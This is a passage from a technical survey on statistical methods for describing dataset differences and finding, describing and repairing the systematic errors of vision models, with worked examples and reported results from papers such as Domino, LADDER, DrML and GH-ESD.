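If people label a small random sample from each set, researchers can estimate the verifier's errors and correct for them. One method is prediction-powered inference, which *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains for surveys and market research. It starts with the model's average over the whole set and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. This works even if the model makes many mistakes, as long as the sample shows their net effect. In the airline example, the model labels 8.4% of the reviews in A as yes. If people check 200 random reviews from A and find 8 true cases, while the model labels 17 of the same 200 as yes, the model's rate in the sample is 4.5 points too high. The corrected estimate is then 8.4 − 4.5 = 3.9%, close to the true 4%.

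Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of items that the model labels yes, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are its sensitivity and specificity, both estimated from human labels. For the reviews in A, this gives (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.04. The rates for B also give 0.04, so the false difference disappears.

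Lee and colleagues show that researchers can measure the model's error rates once and reuse them in the formula if the model's answer depends only on whether the item is a true case. But applying one set of error rates to both sets of reviews only divides the measured difference by *J*, so 2.9 points becomes 3.3 or 3.4, depending on whose rates we use. Fiedler saw the same thing in the biology example, where a shared correction moved the estimate from 12.7 to 33.0 points in the wrong direction. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model got the direction right but gave a difference of 14.9 points, about three times too large. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each set and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between them.

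Labeling each set separately takes many human labels when the difference is small. In 100 reviews from each set that don't mention good food, we would expect five false yeses in A and two in B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People would need to label about 670 such reviews per set to estimate the gap between the two error rates with a standard error of one percentage point. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities, instead of reducing them to yes or no, can affect how efficiently such corrections use human labels.

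*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. It used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Many were dataset comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold of statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%.

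Newer models probably label more accurately, but that may help less than one would hope. Labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. False positives were about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Correction methods brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Uncorrected scores might therefore be a reasonable choice for a user who mainly wants leads to follow up, but not for one who wants to publish a finding.

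### Chance and the number of tests

Even a perfect verifier will find some differences by luck, especially if it tests descriptions on the same items they were based on. Each set in VisDiffBench has 100 web images, and the proposer's three random samples of 20 cover about 49 of them. Roughly half the evidence for a description therefore comes from images that the proposer may have based it on.

Modarressi and colleagues avoided this by holding out half their abstracts for the final check. D5 proposes and scores its descriptions on one half of each dataset, and the human annotators see only texts from the other half. Pope and colleagues split their data by prompt, so replies to the same prompt can't end up on both sides. But held-out data don't protect against a biased verifier, because it will make the same mistakes on new items.

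Testing more candidates also makes a false difference more likely. VisDiff tests 30 candidates at the 5% significance level. If the sets didn't differ at all and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one candidate passed.

Zhong and colleagues dealt with this using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among those kept. It sorts the *p*-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

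$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *k* is its position in the list and *q* is the share of false discoveries the user will accept. It then keeps the first *k*. D5 had produced 3,296 discoveries, and checking them all would have cost too much, so the researchers picked 21 and spent about $1,500 on having people check them. With *q* at 10%, they kept 13.

By the usual calculation, the last of these discoveries, that headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, narrowly fails. It has the thirteenth *p*-value, which is 0.070, above its limit of 13/21 × 0.10 = 0.062. The twelfth is 0.029, well below its limit of 0.057.

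The other eight discoveries may still be true, because their tests may have used too few texts. The researchers chose the number of texts for each test assuming that the verifier's score was about right. For the discoveries they kept, the scores were around 2.5 times too high, so such tests would have needed about six times as many texts to be as sensitive as planned. We also can't estimate how many of the 3,296 discoveries are valid from the 13 out of 21 that passed, because the researchers picked the 21 partly for being likely to pass.

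*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measures how often its method reports false patterns. The method looks for descriptors of the inputs on which a language model fails, and compares them with decoys to judge how strong an association can look by chance. To test it, the researchers kept the descriptors fixed and shuffled the errors, so any finding was false. On the benchmark LongBench v2, with 100 decoys, the method found something in 22.6% of runs, and a finding survived a check on held-out data in 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, these figures fell to 9.8% and 3.7%. But in simulations with equally small samples, the method rarely confirmed a real pattern when error rates differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Unlike the accuracy figures on shuffled image sets, these results cover both false alarms and missed patterns.

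Strict testing needs less extra data than one might expect. A single test at the 5% level needs about 180 images per set to detect the difference in work vests (12% against 4%) four times out of five. The strictest common correction for 61,521 tests, one for each named feature in the large sparse autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, raises this to about 750 images per set.

Many studies of people have only a few hundred texts. For samples this small, Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, developed a method that uses a ready-made sparse autoencoder to record which of several thousand features appear in each text, then tests every feature. Carlson shows why these tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. If a treatment affects 100 of 10,000 features and we test each at the 5% level, we can expect about 595 discoveries, 83% of them false.

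Benjamini-Hochberg relies on assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, and autoencoder features overlap in complicated ways. Carlson therefore estimates the effect of chance from the data. The program multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all the features in that text to preserve the relationships between them. It adds up the results across texts to get a difference for each feature that is caused only by noise, and records the fifth largest. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold for real differences at the value that the fifth-largest noise difference exceeds only 5% of the time. In large samples, the probability of five or more false discoveries is then at most 5%.

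Allowing a few false discoveries can uncover many more real differences. Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which some people read news about inflation, others read about tourism in Miami, and all later explained in their own words why prices had risen. The reanalysis covered 673 responses and 5,548 features. A test that allowed no false discoveries (again with 95% confidence) found three differences, one of them the use of "a" or "an" before "result". Allowing up to four false discoveries gave 17 differences, so at least 13 should be real. The additional findings included more mentions of labour shortages, which the original hand-coded analysis hadn't reported.

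This guarantee covers the features but not their names, which still have to be checked. Much like Dugan and colleagues, Carlson checks a name by having a language model predict from it which held-out texts activate the feature. Carlson counts a name as good if more than 75% of these predictions are right. That is a weak test for rare features. If a feature is active in 5% of texts, a model that always predicts "inactive" will be right 95% of the time, whatever the name. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would reveal a bad name that passed this way.

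## Finding and describing the errors of vision models

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs in a training set show such a tube, a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the lung. It will then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, and its overall accuracy can hide this if most test X-rays of collapsed lungs also show tubes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce slice discovery, the task of finding error slices that nobody has labelled.

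A slice discovery system receives a trained classifier and a set of images with their correct classes. It has to find groups of images that have a high error rate and share a recognisable property, without labels for that property, such as which X-rays show tubes. VisDiff can compare all of a model's errors with all its correct answers, which is one way to start. But models usually fail for several unrelated reasons, and each reason is rarer and harder to find when all the errors are in one set. Most of the methods below therefore either group the errors before describing them or test many possible descriptions separately.

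### Domino

Domino first embeds every image with CLIP or, for medical data, with similar models trained on recordings and doctors' reports. It then sorts the images with a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of *k* hidden groups. Each group *S* has its own typical region of the embedding space, its own mix of true classes and its own mix of predictions. Domino looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising

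$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *z* is an image's embedding, *y* its true class and *ŷ* the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the classes and predictions count. At zero, Domino would group images by appearance alone, so similar X-rays could end up together whether or not the classifier got them right. As γ grows, each group increasingly contains a single kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the classifier called healthy, but its images may look less alike.

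Domino describes a group of images by taking their average embedding, subtracting the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. Without the subtraction, the phrase chosen for a group of bird photographs would often just be "bird". The phrases come from a list prepared in advance, so Domino can't name anything that isn't on the list.

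Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and one or more planted slices, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, making a class coincide with an unrelated property, or giving many images in a subclass the wrong label. Some of the models were simulated, with errors placed at random outside the planted slice. A real model may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that found one of these groups would appear to be wrong.

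Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of slices with a misleading correlation and 39% of slices with wrong labels. The name or a synonym was in the top ten for 49% to 57% of each type. These were large improvements at the time, but a method that misses nearly two thirds of the planted slices can't show that a model has no others. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

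Earlier methods had often grouped images by the classifier's own internal activations. On trained models, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher on precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the planted slice. An image-only model called BiT did just as well as CLIP on these models, so the gain didn't depend on having learned from text. For slices with misleading correlations, the mixture model did worse than simply sorting images by true class and predicted class, possibly because a classifier that relies on one shortcut makes most of its errors in the same direction.

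### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for one main pattern of failure in each class. They train a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original model will classify the image correctly. The direction perpendicular to this classifier's boundary in the embedding space runs from easy images to hard ones. If the classifier also predicts errors well on images it wasn't trained on, the failure is systematic. Otherwise, the errors may have no simple pattern.

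The same direction can be used to choose a caption. Let *r* be the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a cat" and *c* that of a more specific one such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The method scores

$$\hat c = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

by how closely it lines up with the failure direction. This measures only what the specific caption adds to the general one.

In one test, a model was trained to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images, but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, the researchers removed most examples of one animal or object from each of 20 broader classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The top caption named the underrepresented animal or object for 80% of the classes, but each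 class had only five candidate captions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

On chest X-rays, the method disproportionately flagged images taken from front to back, which doctors do when a patient is too ill to stand. These images made up 38% of the X-rays without fluid around the lungs, but 60% of the flagged images and 55% of the model's actual errors. The model may be using the patient's position as a sign of illness. The method is simple because it uses a single direction per class, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class can have several important failures and that the method finds only the most prominent one.

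### Testing an image classifier with sentences

Domino and failure directions both need images of the failure. If the test set contains no waterbirds on land, neither method can reveal that a model misclassifies them. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, which avoids this problem by giving the classifier sentences instead of images. This works for classifiers that take CLIP image embeddings as input, because CLIP embeds sentences in the same space.

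It isn't obvious that this should work, since CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. But the gap between the clusters is nearly the same vector *g* everywhere, and it is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another. A linear classifier with weights *w* has no reason to use *g*, so *w* · *g* is about zero. If an image's embedding is *x* and its caption's is *y*, then

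$$w \cdot x = w \cdot (y + g) = w \cdot y + w \cdot g \approx w \cdot y$$

and the classifier treats the caption much like the image. In practice some accuracy is lost. On photographs of everyday objects, a classifier trained on images had an average F1 of 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Subtracting each cluster's average from its embeddings, which closes the gap, raised the second figure to 0.62.

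The researchers search for error slices by combining attributes, such as a bird species and a place, into sentences and ranking the combinations by the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. They tried this on Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Another test used coloured shapes, and its training images included only orange triangles and green squares. The table compares the accuracy predicted from sentences with the accuracy on real images.

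| Group | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds are very close. For shapes, the method found the two serious failures but also raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a success for the method because the training data contained none, but the model classified almost all of them correctly. Text therefore seems better for deciding which images to collect than for concluding that a model fails on them. Users must also supply the attributes, and some visual properties, such as texture, are hard to describe in words.

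### Hypotheses drawn from retrieved sentences

A user who has to list the attributes will mostly find problems they had already thought of. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have a language model suggest them instead, using sentences related to the classifier's errors. LADDER works on one class at a time:

1. It maps the classifier's internal features into the space of CLIP or a medical equivalent, so that it can compare them with text.
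2. It subtracts the average for misclassified images from the average for correctly classified ones, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the result from a collection of captions or radiology reports.
3. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, it also writes several test sentences.
4. LADDER measures how similar each image is to the test sentences. If the error rate among images with low similarity is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class, they form an error slice.

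Like VisDiff's weakest proposer, LADDER subtracts averages, but it uses the result only to find relevant sentences, which a much stronger model then interprets. The sentences describe gulls and ducks on the ocean for waterbirds, and mention chest tubes for collapsed lungs. In an artificial test where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, GPT-4o worked out from captions that the classifier relied on the boxes' positions. Separate tags such as "yellow box" and "red box" would not have shown this.

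According to LADDER, the classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs with chest tubes and 31% of those without. The 31% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the tubes. LADDER picks sentences that match the difference between images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong, then uses similar sentences to sort images by the classifier's features. An image that scores low may lack a tube, or it may just be one that the classifier tends to get wrong. LADDER also reports a score of 60.3% for the same kind of classifier on patients without tubes.

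The method can also use information that the images don't show. Given the data stored with each mammogram, GPT-4o suggested that the patient's age mattered. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. This evidence is stronger than the figure for tubes because the ages came directly from the records.

### Generated and retrieved test images

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses an image generator to produce many pictures of a known class. A captioning model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the generator makes new pictures from those captions. If the classifier fails on the new pictures more often than expected, the caption describes a real weakness. Unlike an ordinary verifier, the system can generate as much new data as the test requires.

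The classifier may be failing because of oddities in the generator's images. Wiles and colleagues found that the failures also occurred with other generators and with real images from Google's image search. Generated images can also mislead because they don't always match their prompts. On all three of DrML's datasets, accuracy on 20 generated images per group predicted accuracy on real images less well than DrML's sentences did, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 compared with 0.68 to 0.79.

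AdaVision, the system in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), helps a person test a vision model by retrieving existing images on a topic, using the failures already found to guide the next search. Across 100 retrievals per topic, this adaptive search found significantly more failures than a non-adaptive one. In user studies, people also found more bugs with AdaVision than with an ordinary CLIP search. Fine-tuning the tested model on the failures improved its performance on those topics.

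These methods can find weaknesses that a test set doesn't cover. But measuring how common those failures are in practice requires a representative sample, which a deliberate search for failures doesn't provide.

### Objects and their surroundings

Most of this work concerns classifiers that give one answer per image. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so it can detect nine cars in an image correctly and miss the tenth. Marking the whole image as an error would mix the missed car with the nine correct detections. Detectors also tend to fail because of relations between objects, such as a person standing in front of a bicycle, and separate tags such as "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't express these relations well.

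*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, therefore tests complete statements about individual objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro generates some of the statements by listing situations in which a detector might fail, given only a description of the task. For others, a vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and a language model turns recurring properties into statements.

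Qwen2.5-VL then looks at each object and answers whether a statement is true of it. GH-ESD doesn't use the answer itself but the strength, *z*, of the model's preference for each word:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This gives a matching score between 0 and 1, so the verifier can examine the object closely and also give degrees of certainty. In a test on ordinary images, Qwen's scores had a precision at 10 of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for a fast embedding model, but Qwen took 10 seconds per 1,000 images and the embedding model took 0.1. Asking Qwen directly for a number worked much worse than using its preference between "yes" and "no".

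If a statement describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the matching score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5 by score, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the scores and errors in each window. It keeps the statement if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points when the score rises by 0.1. Taking the steepest of many lines makes it easier for a statement to pass by chance. However, a stricter version based on rank correlation gave almost the same results (an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.77) and held up after correction for multiple tests. Both checks are only slightly better than the usual fixed limit on the error rate, which the slope test beat by an average of 3.7% in F1.

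To test the whole system, the researchers built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They collected the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, which marks an object's exact outline. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices each for detection and segmentation, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. The table gives precision for detection among the top 5, 10 and 20 objects. HiBug2 searches combinations of tags, and FACTS groups embeddings after training a model to exaggerate its shortcuts.

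| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD's list is also much easier to read. It returned 102 statements, 74% of which matched a known slice, and covered 90% of the slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, 36% of which matched, and covered 71%. Gemini both proposed GH-ESD's statements and judged the matches, which could favour GH-ESD. For segmentation, GH-ESD's average precision at 10 was 0.81, but the paper gives no scores from rival methods for comparison.

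Most of the useful statements came from Gemini's general knowledge. Using only the statements it wrote from the task description gave a precision at 10 of 0.62, about the same as HiBug2. Using only those drawn from the data gave 0.21, and using both gave 0.73. A language model can apparently guess many of a detector's weaknesses without seeing any images, as long as something else checks the guesses. But the benchmark may favor such guesses, because three experts chose the slices, and they probably think of the same typical difficulties as a model trained on a lot of text about computer vision. A failure specific to one dataset would be harder to guess.

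The benchmark is also cleaner than real data. After defining the slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside them with the correct answer, so the only remaining errors are in those slices. This makes scoring fair, since a method can't lose points for finding a real slice they hadn't defined, but it removes the scattered errors that a real detector would make.

### Did the model use what the description names?

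Nearly all these methods use a separate model to describe the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that this model has no information about how the classifier reached its answer, so it may name something that the misclassified images share but the classifier never used. It may also introduce its own biases. For one group of misclassified photographs of women, Domino produced the word "man" and another method, Bias-to-Text, produced "native".

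Their remedy requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier in two parts. The first part takes the image and predicts concepts such as "black bill" or "medium size". The second part predicts the class from these concepts alone. Any wrong answer must come either from wrong concepts or from how the second part combines them.

CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that most affect the wrong answers. It switches concept *i* off and on and measures how much the final prediction changes:

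$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat y)$$

Here *ĉ* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, *ŷ* is the original prediction, and *D* measures how far the new prediction is from *ŷ*. The method uses a mixture model similar to Domino's to group the misclassified images by the most influential concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that would most change an image's membership if they were switched.

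In Waterbirds, the concept model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain why it mistook the others for waterbirds. CB-SLICE traced one group of errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so this mistake, together with a lake in the background, led to the wrong answer. In other groups, the model predicted every concept correctly, but the combination was so rare in training that the part that predicts the class from the concepts had not learned to classify it. These two kinds of error need different repairs, and a description of the images alone wouldn't distinguish them.

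CB-SLICE also recovered known slices well. On concept models trained in one go, its precision at 10 was 0.83 on Waterbirds (compared with 0.62 for Domino), 0.84 on faces (0.64), 0.91 on cats and dogs (0.86), and 1.00 on pairs of digits (0.41). The Apple paper lists Domino at 1.00 on Waterbirds. The usual version of that test has balanced groups, while Konforti and colleagues kept the proportions of the training data, which left only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. The classifiers differed too, but the rarity of the slice is probably an important reason for Domino's lower score.

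The main drawback is that the user has to train a different kind of model. The table shows accuracy on the weak groups for an ordinary network and for concept models trained in one or two stages.

| Weak group | Ordinary network | Concept model, two stages | Concept model, one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
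| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

On the common groups in these two datasets, the concept models were at most 4 points worse. The weak groups other than landbirds on water contain only 44 to 50 images each, so their figures are rough, but the losses there are too large to ignore. These losses also weaken the argument for using CB-SLICE to examine an existing network, because its explanations are faithful to the concept model, which makes many errors that the ordinary network doesn't.

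The method also needs a label for every relevant concept in every training image, and it can't identify a cause outside those concepts. For Waterbirds, the researchers used 112 concepts for the birds and added four for the backgrounds, where they already knew the problem lay. Konforti and colleagues mention ways to generate concepts automatically or to build a concept model on top of an existing network, which could reduce these limitations.

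Even without a concept model, a description such as "waterbirds on land" can warn users or help them decide which images to collect, whether or not the land causes the errors.

### Repairing the model

A practical test of a discovered slice is whether it helps to fix the model. Researchers usually measure this by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the known group it handles worst. For each suspected attribute, LADDER uses its similarity scores to guess which images have the attribute, then retrains the classifier's last layer on data balanced for it. LADDER then chooses among the resulting classifiers for each new image. The table shows Ghosh and colleagues' reported results. For the medical datasets, the figures are for patients without the misleading sign, such as a chest tube.

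| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair (CelebA) | Collapsed lung | Mammograms (RSNA) | Mammograms (VinDr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

GroupDRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups. Both need people to label the groups. LADDER did at least as well without such labels, and improved on the unrepaired models by about 7 to 37 points.

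Zhang and colleagues at Apple later repeated the repair on Waterbirds and CelebA ten times with slices from four methods. The table shows their results and the precision at 10 they reported for each method.

| Source of slices | Waterbirds: precision | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: precision | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.86 | 89.6% | 0.85 | 87.8% |
| Domino | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.90 | 82.7% |
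| FACTS | 1.00 | 88.9% | 0.90 | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 | 88.2% |

The choice of slices made no clear difference on Waterbirds, where the four results are within 1.5 points of each other and repeated runs of a single method typically varied by 1.4 to 2.8 points. It made a large difference on CelebA, but precision didn't predict the results. FACTS had higher precision than LADDER, yet its repaired model was no better than the unrepaired one in LADDER's table. Ten typical images from a group can all belong to the right slice even when the rest of the group isn't very useful for retraining. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because LADDER used its own repair procedure and the other three methods shared a simpler one.

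DrML repairs a classifier without new photographs by continuing to train it on sentences about the groups it gets wrong. This raised accuracy from 32.3% to 55.6% for waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% for landbirds on water. GroupDRO, which uses labelled images, still did much better on the worst group, reaching 73.7% for waterbirds on land. On a test of recognising gender in faces, DrML raised accuracy for Black people only from 90.0% to 90.8%, but there was less room for improvement.

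Jain and colleagues used their captions to generate 100 images per class, for example of white cats on grass. Training on these images improved accuracy on the matching real images more than training on generic generated images did. Images generated from captions of easy groups did not have this advantage, which suggests that the gain came from describing the right weakness and not just from adding more specific images.

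The Apple researchers tried to repair a detection model that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They gave more weight to training images that GH-ESD had matched to this description. The model's average precision for bicycles, a standard measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. But the repaired model trained with a learning rate five times as high, which may explain some of the gain. The scores cover all bicycles, and the paper gives no separate result for the partly hidden ones.

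## Whether a described shift explains a loss of accuracy

A true difference between old and new data may explain little of why a model does worse on the new data. In an invented example, the driving company's software detects 90% of Boston pedestrians without work vests and 80% of those with them. In Singapore, it detects 85% and 75%, and 12% of pedestrians wear vests instead of 4%. Overall detection falls from 89.6% to 83.8%. If only the share of pedestrians in vests had changed, detection would have fallen by just 0.8 points, even though the software does worse on people in vests. The other 5 points come from something that makes everyone harder to detect, such as rain or a different camera.

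### Splitting the change

This calculation works for any way of sorting the data into groups. Let *s* be a group's share of the old data and *a* the model's accuracy on it, and let *s*′ and *a*′ be the same quantities for the new data. The total change in accuracy is

$$\sum_g (s'_g - s_g)\,a_g \;+\; \sum_g s'_g\,(a'_g - a_g)$$

The first sum is the part due to changed group shares, and the second is the part due to changed accuracy within groups. A single description creates only two groups, the items it fits and the items it doesn't. The first sum then becomes

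$$(\text{difference score}) \times (\text{accuracy where true} - \text{accuracy where false})$$

For the vests, this is 0.08 × (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.008. A description can explain much of the accuracy loss this way only if its difference score and accuracy gap are both large. Systems like VisDiff search for large difference scores, and the error-slice methods search for large accuracy gaps.

If the accuracy gap between the groups has changed, the split depends on whether the first sum uses the old or the new accuracies. The formula fails if a group is missing from the old data, because that group has no old accuracy.

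Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing accuracies only on cases that are common in both datasets. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and give the most weight to cases it can't confidently place. This splits the loss of accuracy into three parts:

- Familiar but difficult cases have become more common.
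- The model does worse on the same kinds of cases than it used to.
- The new data contain cases that were rare or absent before, and the model handles them badly.

One example is a model that predicts from census data whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell because Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, engineers can retrain it on the West Virginia data with more weight on those people. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the engineers need new labels from Maryland or more information about each person. If Maryland has kinds of people that West Virginia lacks, a survey should target them.

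The method can group cases by any property, including whether they fit a description. However, the second part then includes every change that the description leaves out. In the invented example, rain would count as a change within both the vest group and the other group.

Methods of this kind are much older than language models. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) mentions the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which separates a disparity into parts due to changed inputs and changed outcomes. It also points out that work on subpopulations usually looks for groups with poor performance, without examining how a shift contributed to a change in performance.

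### The drop on ImageNetV2

The best-known unexplained drop in image recognition accuracy is on ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, as before, and had paid annotators check the labels in the same way. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

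With 10,000 images, chance would move a score by only about one point, which is too little to explain the loss of accuracy. Newer models also lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies.

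Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to look for a difference that people could understand. Its top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". This presumably refers to a style, since the images came from Flickr. The researchers suggest that timing may explain the difference. All the original ImageNet images date from before 2012, but some of the ImageNetV2 images are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users.

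The researchers also ran VisDiff on each of the 1,000 classes. The new images of dining tables more often showed people posing for a picture, and those of hand-held computers showed apps like Twitter and WhatsApp. The new images of horizontal bars included gymnastics from the 2012 Olympics, which the researchers confirmed by looking at the images. The Olympic images are good evidence that the time range differed. The other examples are weaker evidence, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class and the researchers chose the most notable results from 1,000 comparisons.

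None of this measures how much the difference reduced accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues came closest to measuring that in a separate analysis of ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers. VisDiff's top descriptions of the images that two ResNet models got wrong were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". To check these descriptions, the researchers used an object detector to find images with people, and tested only classes where about half the images had people.

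| Model | With people | Without people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 70.0% | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-101 | 68.8% | 72.3% | 3.6 points |
| Both combined | 74.9% | 77.3% | 2.5 points |

The detector is independent of the models that proposed and ranked the descriptions, so this is evidence that ResNet does worse on images with people. But the gap is small. Even if the old test set had no people and every new image had some, that change alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 3 points. If images with people became 10 percentage points more common, accuracy would fall by about 0.3 points. The gap could be different in classes the researchers left out, but it would have to be several times larger to explain most of the drop.

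Instagram-style photographs may be difficult for other reasons, such as filters or unusual angles, so this calculation doesn't rule out the broader explanation. But if such photographs were 20 percentage points more common in ImageNetV2, models would have to be 55 to 70 points less accurate on them than on other images for that difference in frequency to explain the whole drop. Dunlap and colleagues don't report how common these photographs are or how accurate models are on them, and they present the link to the drop only as a hypothesis.

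### How the new images were chosen

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers a very different explanation, based on "selection frequency", the share of annotators who agree that an image shows the object in its label. Images with a high selection frequency also tend to be easy for models to classify. Recht and colleagues therefore chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, but they estimated each image's frequency from only about ten annotators.

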